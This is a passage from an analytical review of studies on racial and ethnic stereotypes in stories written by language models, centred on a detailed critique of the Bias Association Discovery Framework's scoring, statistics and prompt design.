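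Delilah Washington, the heroine of the sample story about a Black woman, has a lower-status job as an executive assistant at a media company. She faces stereotypes and microaggressions (small everyday slights) from her colleagues, responds with determination and wins a promotion that usually goes to White men. Jack, the White man in the third sample story, is an ordinary person who saves up to travel the world. He meets people of many cultures, takes risks and comes home with a new appreciation of his life. In his story, culture is something he sees abroad, and his difficulties have nothing to do with his race.

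The researchers chose these three stories to illustrate their argument, so the stories can't show how common such plots are. Part of the difference also has an innocent explanation, since Asian women in American technology firms do encounter discrimination, and naming a race in the prompt suggests that race is worth writing about. The objection is stronger if the model rarely gives Asian women other plots, such as saving up to travel the world.

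### Heritage in children's stories

Cultural references are easiest to study in children's stories, where heritage is a common and often welcome theme. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,531 bedtime stories written by GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The prompts stated the parent's identity but not the character's, as in "I am an Asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." They left open whether the parent's ethnicity should affect the story.

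For each ethnic group, Rooein and colleagues calculated how strongly each word's presence in a story correlated with the group. A correlation of 1 would mean that the word appears in all of that group's stories and no others. "Desert" had a correlation of 0.87 with Middle Eastern parents, and "dragon" had a correlation of 0.43 with Asian parents. The word most strongly correlated with African American parents was "Kofi", a boy's name from Ghana, at 0.54, and "ancestor" had a correlation of 0.43. "Family" and "ancestor" had weaker correlations with Latino parents, at 0.17 and 0.14.

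The leading words for White parents were "forest", the name "Lily" and "creature", and those for European Americans included "tree" and "magic". None refers to ancestry or tradition. As discussed earlier, the fairest test for cultural references seemed to be whether stories ever give White characters a heritage, and these stories largely fail it. A European forest may well be a cultural setting too, but English-speaking readers are likely to see it as ordinary fairy-tale scenery.

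Rooein and colleagues also trained a program to read a story and guess the ethnicity given in its prompt. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common group. It identified the child's gender only 58% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common gender label. Names like Ling and Kofi must have made ethnicity much easier to guess, so the 85% doesn't mean the plots differed that much.

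Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the parent wanted. A father who mentions that he is Persian may be asking for a story with Persian elements, and a model that ignored this would be less useful. But he probably didn't have a desert in mind, since most Middle Eastern children don't live in one. Similarly, an African American family may have no connection with Ghana. The models seem to use ethnicity to choose a setting, often a generic one.

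Nationality can affect which character needs help as well as where a story takes place. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South*, by Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh, examines 7,300 stories by five models from 2023. The prompts described an American who teaches, treats or gives orders to another person, and the models sometimes made that person a foreigner. The foreigners were most often from Mexico (1,345 mentions) and India (1,098).

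Nguyen and colleagues read 15 stories for each of nine countries and found many versions of the "perpetual foreigner", a character who never quite belongs in the United States. In one story, an American developer introduces Deepak, a recent immigrant from India, to the local working culture, and Deepak succeeds by combining "Indian diligence and American innovation". In another, a Mexican exchange student named Luis finds programming very difficult and passes the class with an American's help. Chinese students who needed help commonly went on to greater success, such as graduating at the top of the class.

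The researchers selected these stories from a set of 500,000 because they mentioned a nationality, and every prompt put an American in charge, so the stories can't show how often models portray foreigners this way. Comparing nationalities within the set is more informative. Among the stories about personal relationships, 39% of those with a British character made that character a romantic partner, compared with 17% of those with a Chinese character.

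### Texts that resemble one another

Cheng and colleagues argue that stock themes make members of a group seem interchangeable. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) measured this directly in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. Social psychologists had found that people tend to see lower-status groups as less varied than higher-status ones, and Lee and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's writing had the same bias.

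The researchers asked the language model for texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They used 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and tragic stories, and collected 500 texts for each combination of format and group, or 52,000 in total. A second language model then converted each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meaning and grammar. The researchers compared every pair of texts from the same prompt by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

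Texts about White Americans were the most varied. Pairs of texts about African Americans were more alike than pairs about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, those about Asian Americans by 0.31 and those about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. These differences are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. The difference between women and men was much smaller, at 0.04 standard deviations, and there was no gender difference among White Americans.

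The racial differences had the same direction under six other measures of similarity. The analysis overstates their statistical certainty because it treated almost 13 million pairs of texts as independent observations, although each text belongs to 499 of them. Small changes to a prompt can also considerably alter how strong the bias appears.

A similarity score doesn't show what the texts have in common. The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice", and in both the hero defies stereotypes and inspires others to rise above them. Racial hardship may therefore be part of what makes these texts alike. Lee and colleagues pooled the formats when they estimated the racial gaps, so their main results don't show whether the gap is wider in tragic stories than in funny ones.

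*Biased Tales* provides a partial test with longer stories and newer models, and its results are mixed. Rooein and colleagues found little difference between ethnic groups in how varied the stories were. Nationality mattered more. Stories for Italian parents were the most varied and those for Sri Lankan parents the least, with a gap of 17 percentage points in similarity. So a story can reveal a character's ethnicity through details such as a desert or a dragon without being more repetitive than other stories.

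*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on variety in what models write, treats sameness as the central failure in portrayals of social groups because it hides how much people differ. A developer who agreed could aim for a wider range of stories about each group without having to make every group's stories alike.

### Asking models directly, and testing newer ones

Asking a model what it associates with each group is easier than generating and comparing thousands of stories. Nicolas and Caliskan did this in 2025 and found that the answers predicted the models' stories. They found similar dimensions whether they asked for cultural stereotypes, meaning what most people think, or for the model's own associations. Their models included ChatGPT 4.5, released that year, so the approach isn't limited to models of the GPT-3.5 generation.

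This is useful evidence that the lists of characteristics reflect something more general about the models, but weaker evidence about race. Only about ten of the 87 social categories are racial, ethnic or national groups, and the others range from nurses and vegans to criminals. Answers that distinguish nurses from criminals could predict stories well across the whole set without showing much about how stories with Black and Asian characters differ.

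Direct questions also produce few references to work. In the 2024 version, Nicolas and Caliskan found that occupations made up 3.5% of the characteristics ChatGPT listed, compared with 21% for ability and 17% for morality. People's answers to the same question had similar proportions. But a story's main character often needs a job, and a model that never lists "engineer" as a characteristic may still make a character an engineer. Researchers who want to study occupations therefore still have to read stories.

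A conventional format also leaves less room for racial differences than an open-ended story does. For *Understanding Asian Stereotyping and Bias in LLMs*, a student project at Stanford, Huang asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and two smaller models to write profiles for users of six ethnic groups. Several models included a line for a university degree in profiles for Asian business leaders, but did so less consistently for other groups. For dating profiles, Llama 3.2 suggested nearly the same hobbies to everyone, starting with hiking and cooking.

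The findings on culture have held up better on newer models than some other findings have. The bedtime stories, which GPT-4o and its contemporaries wrote in late 2024 and early 2025, emphasize heritage in the same way as the personas from 2022 and 2023 that Cheng and colleagues studied. The comparison with human writers and the measurement of sameness used OpenAI's models from those earlier years, and the bedtime stories only partly support the result on sameness.

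The flattering tone is not universal in the models of 2026. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) tested AI companions, which are chatbots with a personality and a background, on GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. The companions differed in race but were otherwise identical. Ministral rated all the non-White companions as more aggressive than the White one, and the gap for Indigenous companions was more than three times the gap for Asian ones. It also rated Black, Hispanic and Indigenous companions as more submissive, which is hard to reconcile with any single stereotype. In another of the three models, the only racial difference in aggression was that Asian companions scored lower than White ones. These are ratings and not stories, but they suggest that a model's racial associations can be unfavourable when it scores a character instead of describing one.

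## Finding racial associations without a list of stereotypes

The log-odds method avoids the gaps in published lists of stereotypes, but it counts single words, so it can't detect a phrase like "bridges cultural divides" or identify which of two characters the phrase describes. In *Discovering Bias Associations through Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025) had a second language model read each story and describe its characters in short phrases, then tested which phrases were associated with which group. They call this method the Bias Association Discovery Framework. The conference version of the paper is *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026).

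### From stories to descriptors

Each prompt asked for a story of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in a real-world situation at a given place. The 87 places fall into ten categories. Sports has 12 places, as does arts and leisure, while economics has five, including a bank and a stock exchange. For race, the prompts used eight characters, a man and a woman from each of four groups: Zhang and Yue (Asian), Lamar and Zuri (Black), Khalid and Huda (Middle Eastern), and Jim and Amy (White). There were no Hispanic characters.

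Each two-character story about race paired two men or two women of different races. The four races give six pairs of men and six pairs of women. With ten stories for each of the 12 pairs at each of the 87 places, there are 10,440 stories. Each race therefore has 60 character descriptions per place, or 5,220 in total. The one-character version has twice as many stories but the same number of descriptions, so the two versions are easy to compare.

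Most of the stories came from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, then listed each character's essential characteristics, including social role, personality, emotions, beliefs and goals, and left out passing details such as sitting with a friend. It checked this list against the story and removed anything the text did not support.

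Next, Qwen split compound descriptors, so that "confident public speaker" became "confident" and "public speaker". It also removed details that would make stories hard to compare, changing "plays with John after class" to "plays with a friend after class".

Different stories rarely use identical words, so a separate program merged descriptors with similar meanings. It compared descriptors by cosine similarity, as Lee and colleagues did in their study of sameness, and used a cut-off of 0.63 to decide which to merge. For example, "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter" became a single descriptor. The program labeled each merged group with one of its descriptors, picked at random, so a label may be more specific than many of the phrases it represents.

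After the statistical tests, Qwen removed any descriptor that is true of a group by definition, such as "female" for women. It removed a descriptor only if it could never apply to anyone outside the group. "Explores Arab culture" stayed on the list for Middle Eastern characters because a White tourist could do the same.

### The score and the test

Pan and colleagues give each descriptor Y a distinctiveness score for each group A, separately for each category of place:

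S(Y, A) = (n_A(Y) − min n_B(Y)) / N_A

Here n_A(Y) is the number of group A's character descriptions that contain the descriptor, and min n_B(Y) is the lowest such number among the other groups. N_A is the total number of descriptions of group A in that category. If group A has the lowest number of all the groups, its score is zero.

They also run a chi-squared test, which checks whether the descriptor's frequency differs between the groups by more than chance would explain. The test squares the difference between each observed count and the count expected if every group had the same rate, divides each square by the expected count, and adds up the results. With four groups, the total must exceed 7.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An association counts if the test is significant and the group's score is above zero.

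The study reports no raw counts for individual associations, so this example uses invented numbers. In this example, "entrepreneur" describes 18 Black characters in the economics stories, 12 Middle Eastern ones, 6 White ones and 4 Asian ones. Five places with 60 descriptions each give 300 descriptions per group. Equal rates would put 10 entrepreneurs in each group, so the differences are 8, 2, −4 and −6. Their squares add up to 120, and dividing by 10 gives 12. The characters who are not entrepreneurs add 120/290, or about 0.4. The total of 12.4 is well above 7.81.

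The score for Black characters is (18 − 4)/300, or 0.047. Middle Eastern characters score 0.027, White characters 0.007 and Asian characters zero. "Entrepreneur" therefore counts as an association for the three groups with scores above zero, including White characters, who are entrepreneurs less often than average.

This happens because the formula subtracts the lowest count among the other groups. Pan and colleagues say a high score indicates that a descriptor is much more frequent for one group than for any other, but to show that, the formula would have to subtract the highest count instead. In the example, only Black characters would then have a positive score, (18 − 12)/300 = 0.02.

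The same problem affects one of the study's most prominent results. In the two-character stories set in healthcare, "nervous" is among the highest-scoring associations for both White and Asian characters. The model may portray both groups as unusually nervous, or it may portray three groups as equally nervous and one as unusually calm. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, so a reader would need the counts for all four groups.

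*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of stories, uses a stricter rule. It counts an association only if a group's characters have a characteristic at least twice as often as characters overall, and it corrects for the number of tests. In the invented example, even Black characters would miss the threshold, at 1.8 times the overall rate.

### Entrepreneurs, doctors and cultural bridges

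The basic prompts don't specify a tone, and most of the two-character stories were cheerful, with characters who cooperate and settle their differences, so Pan and colleagues also wrote balanced and negative versions. Even with the basic prompts, stories about a single character differed by race. In economics, "entrepreneur" was distinctive of Black and Middle Eastern characters, "focused on family obligations" of Middle Eastern ones and "considers financial decisions" of White ones. "Determined" was distinctive of Black characters in economics and of Middle Eastern ones in law and policy.

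In law and policy settings, Black characters were also associated with "reflects on systemic racism". The setting alone can't explain a difference between races, because characters of every race visited the same nine places, though such thoughts do fit some of them, including a police station, a prison and a human rights organization. The prompt didn't ask for stories about hardship either. For White characters, the highest-scoring descriptor was "nostalgic", at arts venues and sports grounds.

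The table sorts the leading descriptors from the two-character stories, using the study's list of the top ten for each race.

| Group | Occupation and success | Culture and origin | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | seasoned financial analyst, engineer, brilliant | immigrant | focused, determined, nervous |
| Black | successful entrepreneur, activist, skilled, innovative | American, studies African American artists | addresses racial tensions, passionate, enthusiastic |
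| Middle Eastern | successful entrepreneur | bridges cultural divides, explores Arab culture, shares family traditions | (none) |
| White | seasoned professional, experienced, brilliant | (none) | nervous, anxious, finds joy in nature |

The contrast in the culture column is the clearest result. Nine of the ten leading descriptors for Middle Eastern characters concern culture or family tradition, and none of those for White characters do. Some of the nine are near-duplicates, such as "bridges cultural divides" in healthcare and "bridges cultural gaps" in media, but they come from five categories of place, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. The result also agrees with the personas and bedtime stories described earlier, in which White characters had no visible heritage.

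The design encouraged the theme of cultural bridges, because every two-character story about race brought together people of two races and named both. The top ten descriptors for the one-character stories include none on this theme. However, the pairing doesn't explain why the Middle Eastern character in particular should do the bridging, since Khalid and Jim both cross the same divide when they become friends.

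Pairing may also explain the nervous White characters, who are likewise missing from the top ten for one-character stories. The model may tend to portray White people as uneasy around someone of another race. Or it may often pair a nervous character with a reassuring one, whatever their races, and tend to make the White character the nervous one. Stories that paired Jim with another White man would help to separate these explanations, but the study has none.

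The choice of places affects the results for occupations too. "Medical professional" ranked among the highest associations for Asian and Middle Eastern characters, but only in healthcare, where all the stories are set in places such as hospitals, pharmacies and nursing homes. These characters worked there more often than characters of at least one other race, who may have been patients or visitors. This does not show that the model would make an Asian character a doctor in a story set elsewhere. Similarly, "immigrant" was distinctive of Asian characters in law and policy, where the settings include an embassy.

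Pan and colleagues present "entrepreneur" for Black characters and "medical professional" for Asian ones as associations that go beyond commonly expected stereotypes. The Asian doctor is already a familiar American stereotype, so the Black entrepreneur is a better example. Like "leader" and "powerful" in GPT-3.5's personas of Black people, it could be a side effect of developers' attempts to counter older stereotypes, although the study doesn't test this.

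The themes are more trustworthy than the exact rankings, which are inconsistent. Besides the top ten for each race, the study gives an overall top ten for the same two-character stories. Every association in the overall list should also appear in the list for its own race, because any association that outranks it within that race would also outrank it overall. Six of the ten are missing from those lists, including "medical professional" for both groups.

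### Why two characters produce more associations

The two-character stories yielded 2,559 racial associations, compared with 1,539 in the one-character stories. Pan and colleagues conclude that two-character stories reveal associations better because they contain richer interactions. That may be so, but the need to distinguish two characters could also lead a model to give them contrasting traits.

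But the additional associations are weaker on average. The mean scores for each race ranged from 0.0028 to 0.0039 in the one-character stories and from 0.0018 to 0.0023 in the two-character ones. If interactions between characters just gave the model more to mention, there would be more descriptors to test and so more false positives. The pattern also doesn't hold for religion, where the one-character stories produced more associations for every group.

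The number of associations is a poor measure of bias. In the two-character stories, White characters had 630 associations and Black characters had 590, but this does not show that the model stereotypes White people more. The total gives "experienced" the same weight as "addresses racial tensions", and a group can collect many associations just by rarely having the lowest count.

### Three small models

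Pan and colleagues ran the two-character prompts on two other models. The table shows how many racial associations each model produced, with some of the highest-scoring ones.

| Model | Racial associations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,559 | nervous (White, Asian), medical professional (Asian, Middle Eastern) |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1,807 | nervous (White, Asian), international student (Middle Eastern), works with law enforcement (White) |
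| Qwen3-8B | 3,089 | quiet (Asian), anxious (White), software engineer (Black), researcher (Middle Eastern) |

Qwen's results for Asian characters come closest to a well-known stereotype. The characters were "quiet" in education and in arts and leisure, "silent" in healthcare and "waiting quietly" in law and policy. Yet in economics they were "loud", possibly because the program merged "quiet" with "loud". Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so they can have a high cosine similarity. If the program merged the two, a random choice of label could have produced either word.

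Associations between race and occupation were not very consistent across models. "Engineer" was a leading descriptor for Asian characters in Llama 3B's technology stories, while "software engineer" was one for Black characters in Qwen's. The most consistent finding was that all three models described White characters in healthcare stories as nervous or anxious. This does not match any familiar stereotype of White people, but a method that starts without a list can still find it.

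The larger Llama model had fewer racial associations than the smaller one, but more associations for women, men and all four religious groups. The larger model was built to handle images as well as text, so the two differed in more than size. All three models are small, and the leading commercial models of 2026 might behave differently.

### Transplanting the model's internal representations

One variant of the experiment changes Llama 3B's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every word or word fragment in a prompt. Pan and colleagues took the second layer's representations of the words naming the two characters and the place. They inserted these into the third layer as the model processed another prompt, which asked for a story about a row of X's. The model then wrote its story as if this prompt had named the characters and the place.

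This produced 2,706 racial associations, slightly more than the ordinary prompts did. Several were about business, including "sales representative" for White and Asian characters, "financial analyst" for White ones and "businessman" for Middle Eastern ones. "Makes friends across cultures" was again distinctive of Middle Eastern characters.

Pan and colleagues call this an exploratory addition and suggest that it can reveal biases that ordinary prompts hide, but the evidence for that is thin. Representations in the second layer probably still mostly contain information about the words themselves, in which case the transplant works much like a strangely worded prompt, and almost any change to a prompt can be expected to produce a different set of associations. The transplant also seems to lose information, since associations for Christian characters fell from 722 to 225.

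### How small the differences are

The average scores are tiny. Each race has 60 character descriptions per place, so it has 300 in economics and 720 in sports or arts and leisure. A score of 0.002, close to the average for race in the two-character stories, is a gap of 0.6 descriptions in economics and 1.4 in sports. The typical association would therefore rest on about one more character than the lowest-scoring group has.

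A gap that small should rarely pass the chi-squared test. If a descriptor appears with only one group, it needs at least three mentions to be significant, which gives a score between 0.004 and 0.01. Lower scores are possible because other groups can count too. For example, a descriptor with five mentions in one group, one in each of two others and none in the last passes the test. The three groups with mentions all count, and their average gap is 2.3 descriptions.

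No other combination of counts gives a smaller average gap. Even in the largest categories, that gap corresponds to a score of 0.0032, but the reported averages for the four races are between 0.0018 and 0.0023. The published averages therefore can't have come from the published formula and an ordinary chi-squared test. Perhaps the calculation divided by all 5,220 descriptions of each race instead of those in one category. An average of 0.002 would then mean a gap of about ten descriptions, or roughly 2% of a typical category.

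This would make the results considerably more credible, though the average difference would still be small. The strongest associations are presumably much larger than the average, but the study lists them without scores or counts, so readers cannot tell whether "medical professional" applied to 5% of Asian characters in healthcare or to half of them.

### Too many tests

Pan and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests. The method tests every descriptor in every category of place, and free descriptions produce many descriptors. If each category had 1,000, there would be 10,000 tests for race, and about 500 would be significant by chance alone. Each significant test can produce an association for every group except the lowest, so those 500 could produce as many as 1,500 of them, compared with the 2,559 associations the study reports.

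The chi-squared test can also wrongly flag rare descriptors, because it is an approximation that works badly with small counts. Suppose a descriptor appears three times in a category, and chance alone decides which group each mention falls in. The probability that all three fall in the same group is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The chi-squared approximation gives 2.9%, so the test would count the descriptor as significant.

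The reported p-values can be used to judge roughly how much of the list could be false alarms. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. The p-values of false alarms should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and the cut-off of 0.05, with an average near 0.025, while those of strong associations are close to zero. For race in the two-character stories, the averages lie between 0.0155 and 0.0170, so the list probably contains some real differences and a substantial number of false alarms.

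Shuffling the race labels at random and repeating the analysis would give a better estimate of how many false alarms to expect in the real results, because any associations found after shuffling would be due to chance. Pan and colleagues have released their stories, so other researchers could run this check.

### What the validation covered

Pan and colleagues checked the automated steps by hand on 50 randomly chosen stories. Of the descriptors Qwen extracted, 93% were correct, and it found 99% of those it should have found. It split compound descriptors correctly 97% of the time. The merging program never combined descriptors with different meanings, and it scored 0.89 out of 1 for grouping those with the same meaning. In a separate sample of 100 descriptors, Qwen was right 98% of the time about whether a descriptor was true of only one group by definition.

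The extraction results are good, and they make it unlikely that Qwen invented most of the descriptors. The merging figures are less impressive, because the researchers chose the cut-off of 0.63 for its balanced scores on the same measures. The last figure also depends on how many of the 100 sampled descriptors were true by definition. If only two were, a program that never removed anything would also have been right 98% of the time.

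All 50 stories came from Llama 3B, and they covered gender and religion as well as race, so perhaps 17 of them concerned race. That is too few to show whether Qwen makes the same mistakes for every group. Qwen's input included each character's name, and usually their race. If Qwen were slightly more likely to call a hesitant Asian character "quiet" than a hesitant White character, the study would attribute Qwen's stereotype to the model that wrote the story. With 7% of descriptors incorrect and average differences between groups of 2% or less, even a modest imbalance in the errors could produce many of the weaker associations. Hiding names and races from Qwen, as Sheng and colleagues did for their human raters in 2019, would have reduced this risk.

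The validation also could not detect problems with the prompts, which identified characters with labels such as "Lamar, black race" and "Khalid, middle-east race". Hardly anyone would use these labels when asking for a story. Asian characters were labeled differently, as in "Zhang, an Asian", so the wording varied with the race. Each group also had only two names. The Asian names, Zhang and Yue, are both Chinese, so the results may not apply to characters called Priya or Kenji. Repeating the experiment with twenty names per group and ordinary phrasing would show which associations come from the race and which come from the label.

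## What changes when the prompt asks for hardship

The prompt for the two-character stories left the tone open, and most of the stories were cheerful. Pan and colleagues suspected that the cheerful tone hid some of the model's associations, so they had Llama 3.2 3B write the stories twice more, once with a prompt for a mixture of good and bad events and once with a prompt for bad ones. The characters and places stayed the same, and each prompt again produced 10,440 stories about race.

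### The three prompts

The open-tone prompt is a single sentence that gives the characters, the place and the maximum length.

The balanced prompt adds that the story should authentically reflect real life, "with both positive and negative experiences". It asks for the story to develop naturally, without forcing a happy ending or artificially avoiding conflict. The story should include any difficulties that come up and any real happiness or support, and its events and emotions should be believable.

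The negative prompt is nearly identical to the balanced one, but it mentions only "negative experiences" and leaves out the phrase about happiness and support. Both prompts include the line about not forcing a happy ending, though Pan and colleagues describe the negative prompt as discouraging positive resolutions.

None of the prompts suggests a particular kind of trouble, so the characters could lose a wallet, fail an exam or quarrel over a parking space. If the kind of trouble varies with the characters' race, that difference comes from the model.

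### How the leading descriptors change

When the prompt leaves the tone open, the ten leading descriptors for Asian characters include "brilliant", "engineer" and "seasoned financial analyst". Under the negative prompt, eight of the top ten are forms of anxiety or frustration, and the other two are "struggles to communicate" and "part of marginalized immigrant group".

Under the negative prompt, "successful entrepreneur", "skilled" and "innovative" disappear from the descriptors for Black characters. Six of their ten descriptors are also forms of anxiety or frustration, but the list begins with "experiences racial scrutiny", in arts and leisure settings, and includes "struggles with racial tensions", in media settings. Middle Eastern characters mostly bridged cultures and shared traditions before the prompt asked for bad events. With the negative prompt, the stories give them language barriers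 and refugee status.

White characters also become miserable under the negative prompt. All ten of their descriptors are words like "nervous", "frustrated" and "exasperated". None mentions race, culture or origin, so their distress apparently doesn't come from their identity.

Stories about Black characters already featured racism when the prompt left the tone open. "Addresses racial tensions" and "activist" were among their leading descriptors. In Cheng and colleagues' sample story about a Black woman, the heroine also meets prejudice and racism, although the prompt only requested a story. The negative prompt changes the character from someone who acts on racial tensions, perhaps as a journalist, to someone who struggles with them without making obvious progress.

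The shared descriptors are less informative than they look. "Feels frustrated" is in the top ten for Asian, Black and White characters in both sports and the workplace, and "anxious" is in the top ten for the same groups in technology. The distinctiveness score only compares each group's count with the lowest group's count, so these entries show that Middle Eastern characters were frustrated or anxious less often than the others, not that Asian or Black characters were unusually frustrated. The racial content of the lists is in the few descriptors that name a cause.

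The prompt behind each example also matters. Pan and colleagues introduce their findings with two associations, Black characters as successful entrepreneurs and Asian characters as struggling to communicate. The first comes from the open-tone prompt and the second from the negative one. With an open tone, the model portrays both groups favorably, so presenting these examples together misleadingly suggests that it portrays Black characters favorably and Asian characters unfavorably.

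### The balanced prompt is not a halfway point

Pan and colleagues write that the balanced results lie between the other two. For Asian characters, they are much closer to the negative results. Nine of the ten descriptors concern distress or difficulty, including "under pressure" and "faces language barriers", and the tenth is "immigrant".

Black characters are described quite differently under the same prompt. They are "empathetic", "resilient" and "confident", they listen attentively, and they offer encouragement at work and in education. One is a software engineer. Only one of the ten descriptors, "showed frustration", describes unhappiness, and none is about racial tension, which appears in the lists for both other prompts.

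Seven of the ten descriptors for White characters under this prompt are forms of nervousness or hesitation. Every story pairs characters of different races, so the model may often be writing about a worried White or Asian character and a Black character who encourages them. The wise Black friend who exists to help a White lead is familiar from American films, so even an entirely favourable list of descriptors for Black characters could still reflect a stereotype. The lists don't show who encouraged whom, so checking this would require reading the stories in pairs.

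The occupations linked to each group also change with the prompt. "Engineer" was a leading descriptor for Asian characters in technology stories with an open tone, but under the balanced prompt "software engineer" was a leading descriptor for Black and White characters. Because the stereotype moves to other groups when the prompt gets longer, it is weak evidence of what the model associates with Asian people.

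### Whether hardship produces more associations

Pan and colleagues conclude that the negative prompt consistently yields the most associations. The table gives their counts, with totals added.

| Group | Open tone | Balanced | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 684 | 651 | 674 |
| Black | 590 | 591 | 632 |
| Middle Eastern | 655 | 634 | 643 |
| White | 630 | 701 | 690 |
| All races | 2,559 | 2,577 | 2,639 |
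| Women and men | 444 | 674 | 853 |
| All religions | 2,987 | 3,030 | 3,151 |

The conclusion is right for gender, where the number of associations nearly doubles. For race, the total rises by only 3%, and Black characters are the only group whose count is highest under the negative prompt. The counts for Asian and Middle Eastern characters are highest under the open-tone prompt, and the count for White characters is highest under the balanced prompt.

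The small rise for race, from 2,559 to 2,639 associations, may be due to chance. If the associations were independent, the difference would be about 1.1 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They are not independent, because one descriptor can count for up to three groups, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. By the same rough calculation, the increase for gender is about 11 standard errors.

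The model seems to treat men and women more differently when the story involves misfortune. Under the negative prompt, the leading descriptors for women are nearly all forms of anxiety and frustration, while those for men include "supportive", "apologetic" and, in law and policy, "incarcerated". The longer prompt might instead have produced more varied stories, with more descriptors to test and therefore more associations, but this is less likely because the count for race should then have risen sharply too.

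For race, the number of associations doesn't reflect most of what changed. If "struggles to communicate" replaces "brilliant" on the list for Asian characters, the count stays the same. The average scores changed slightly more than the counts. They rose from 0.0018 to 0.0023 for Asian characters and from 0.0023 to 0.0027 for White characters, rose less for Black characters, and fell slightly for Middle Eastern characters. The average p-values stayed between 0.0155 and 0.0170 under all three prompts, so the lists for hardship probably contain about as many false positives as the others.

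### What else the prompts changed

The open-tone prompt differs from the other two in several ways. The balanced and negative prompts request bad events, but they also insist on authenticity, believable emotions and the complexity of human relations. The open-tone prompt mentions a real-world situation only in passing. A model might add racism to a story because the prompt demands realism, whether or not the story has to be sad.

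The balanced and negative prompts make a better comparison, because both demand realism and differ by only a few words. For Black characters, racial scrutiny and racial tensions are in the top ten under the negative prompt but not under the balanced one, which suggests that demanding realism was not enough to put them there. For Asian characters, language barriers appear under the balanced prompt too, so permitting conflict may have been enough in their case.

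Pan and colleagues did not include an explicitly positive prompt. They used the open tone as the cheerful condition because most of its stories were cheerful, but a model may write differently when the prompt requires a cheerful story. A fourth prompt could have replaced "negative experiences" in the negative prompt with "positive experiences". If Black characters still faced racial tension in stories that were supposed to be happy, that would be much stronger evidence of a fixed plot.

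A happier or sadder prompt usually changes the subject of a story as well as its mood. Abid and colleagues, for example, found that the word "luxurious" in a prompt shifted a story about Muslims towards restaurants. The format of a request can also matter, even when its tone stays the same. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared ways of prompting models to speak as members of a demographic group. "Resilience" and "strength" were among the ten most frequent distinctive words for Black men, but interview-style prompts could reduce stereotyped answers. Testing one wording for each tone is therefore not enough to establish how asking for hardship affects stories in general, particularly with a single small model.

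### Praise and criticism in the same answer

Another way to compare good and bad content is to ask for both at once. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Gender and Racial Stereotypes*, Malik (2023) had GPT-3.5 describe people of five races in 99 professions, giving each person two positive qualities and one negative one. Malik then converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured how similar they were.

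The prompt's three examples were all stereotyped. They described an Asian teacher as striving for perfection but sometimes strict, a White doctor as competent and caring but sometimes aloof, and a Hispanic actor as passionate and expressive but sometimes fiery. Malik reasoned that an unbiased model would reject the examples, but prompts include examples so that the model will follow their pattern. The phrase "they are said to be" also invites the model to report a group's reputation rather than describe a person.

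The results suggest that the examples had an effect. The table shows how similar the descriptions of each race were across professions.

| Group | Example in the prompt | Similarity of praise | Similarity of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | Yes | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| White | Yes | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Asian | Yes | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Black | No | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Indian | No | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The three groups with an example have the three highest scores in both columns. With only five groups this could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-3.5 copied the examples from one profession to the next. The prompt therefore partly explains Malik's finding that the model repeats known stereotypes.

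Praise was more uniform than criticism for every race. This is consistent with models reusing a few compliments for each group, but the praise contained two qualities and the criticism only one, which may affect the similarity scores. Malik also compared descriptions of people of different races in the same profession. Their average similarity was 0.77, and Malik counted anything below 0.95 as a sign of bias. A fairer threshold would be the similarity between two descriptions of the same race and profession, since the model would presumably vary its wording there too.

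*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) separates flattering stereotypes from unflattering ones more carefully than earlier work, but not for race. It gave six models sentences based on Reddit posts and had them choose ten times between a stereotyped version of each and its opposite. The score is 0 if the choices split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous. For gender, the score averaged 0.293 on unflattering stereotypes and 0.200 on flattering ones, and unflattering stereotypes scored higher in all six models. Random choices would average about 0.246, because ten coin flips usually don't split evenly. The score doesn't show whether a model favoured the stereotype or its opposite, and the flattering and unflattering sentences came from different posts.

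### Explaining success and failure

Readers will think better of a character who fails an exam because it was unfair than of one who fails because of laziness. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models explain success and failure differently for different groups. They drew on the social psychology theory of attribution, which divides explanations into internal ones, such as effort and ability, and external ones, such as luck and the difficulty of the task.

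A prompt might state that a named person had come top of a programming class, or had failed it. The model then chose between effort, ability, difficulty and luck as the reason. Names indicated race, with five men's and five women's names for each of six groups. Raj and colleagues subtracted the external probabilities from the internal ones:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model gives effort a probability of 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1, then d is 0.4. A high score means the model credits the person for a success or blames them for a failure.

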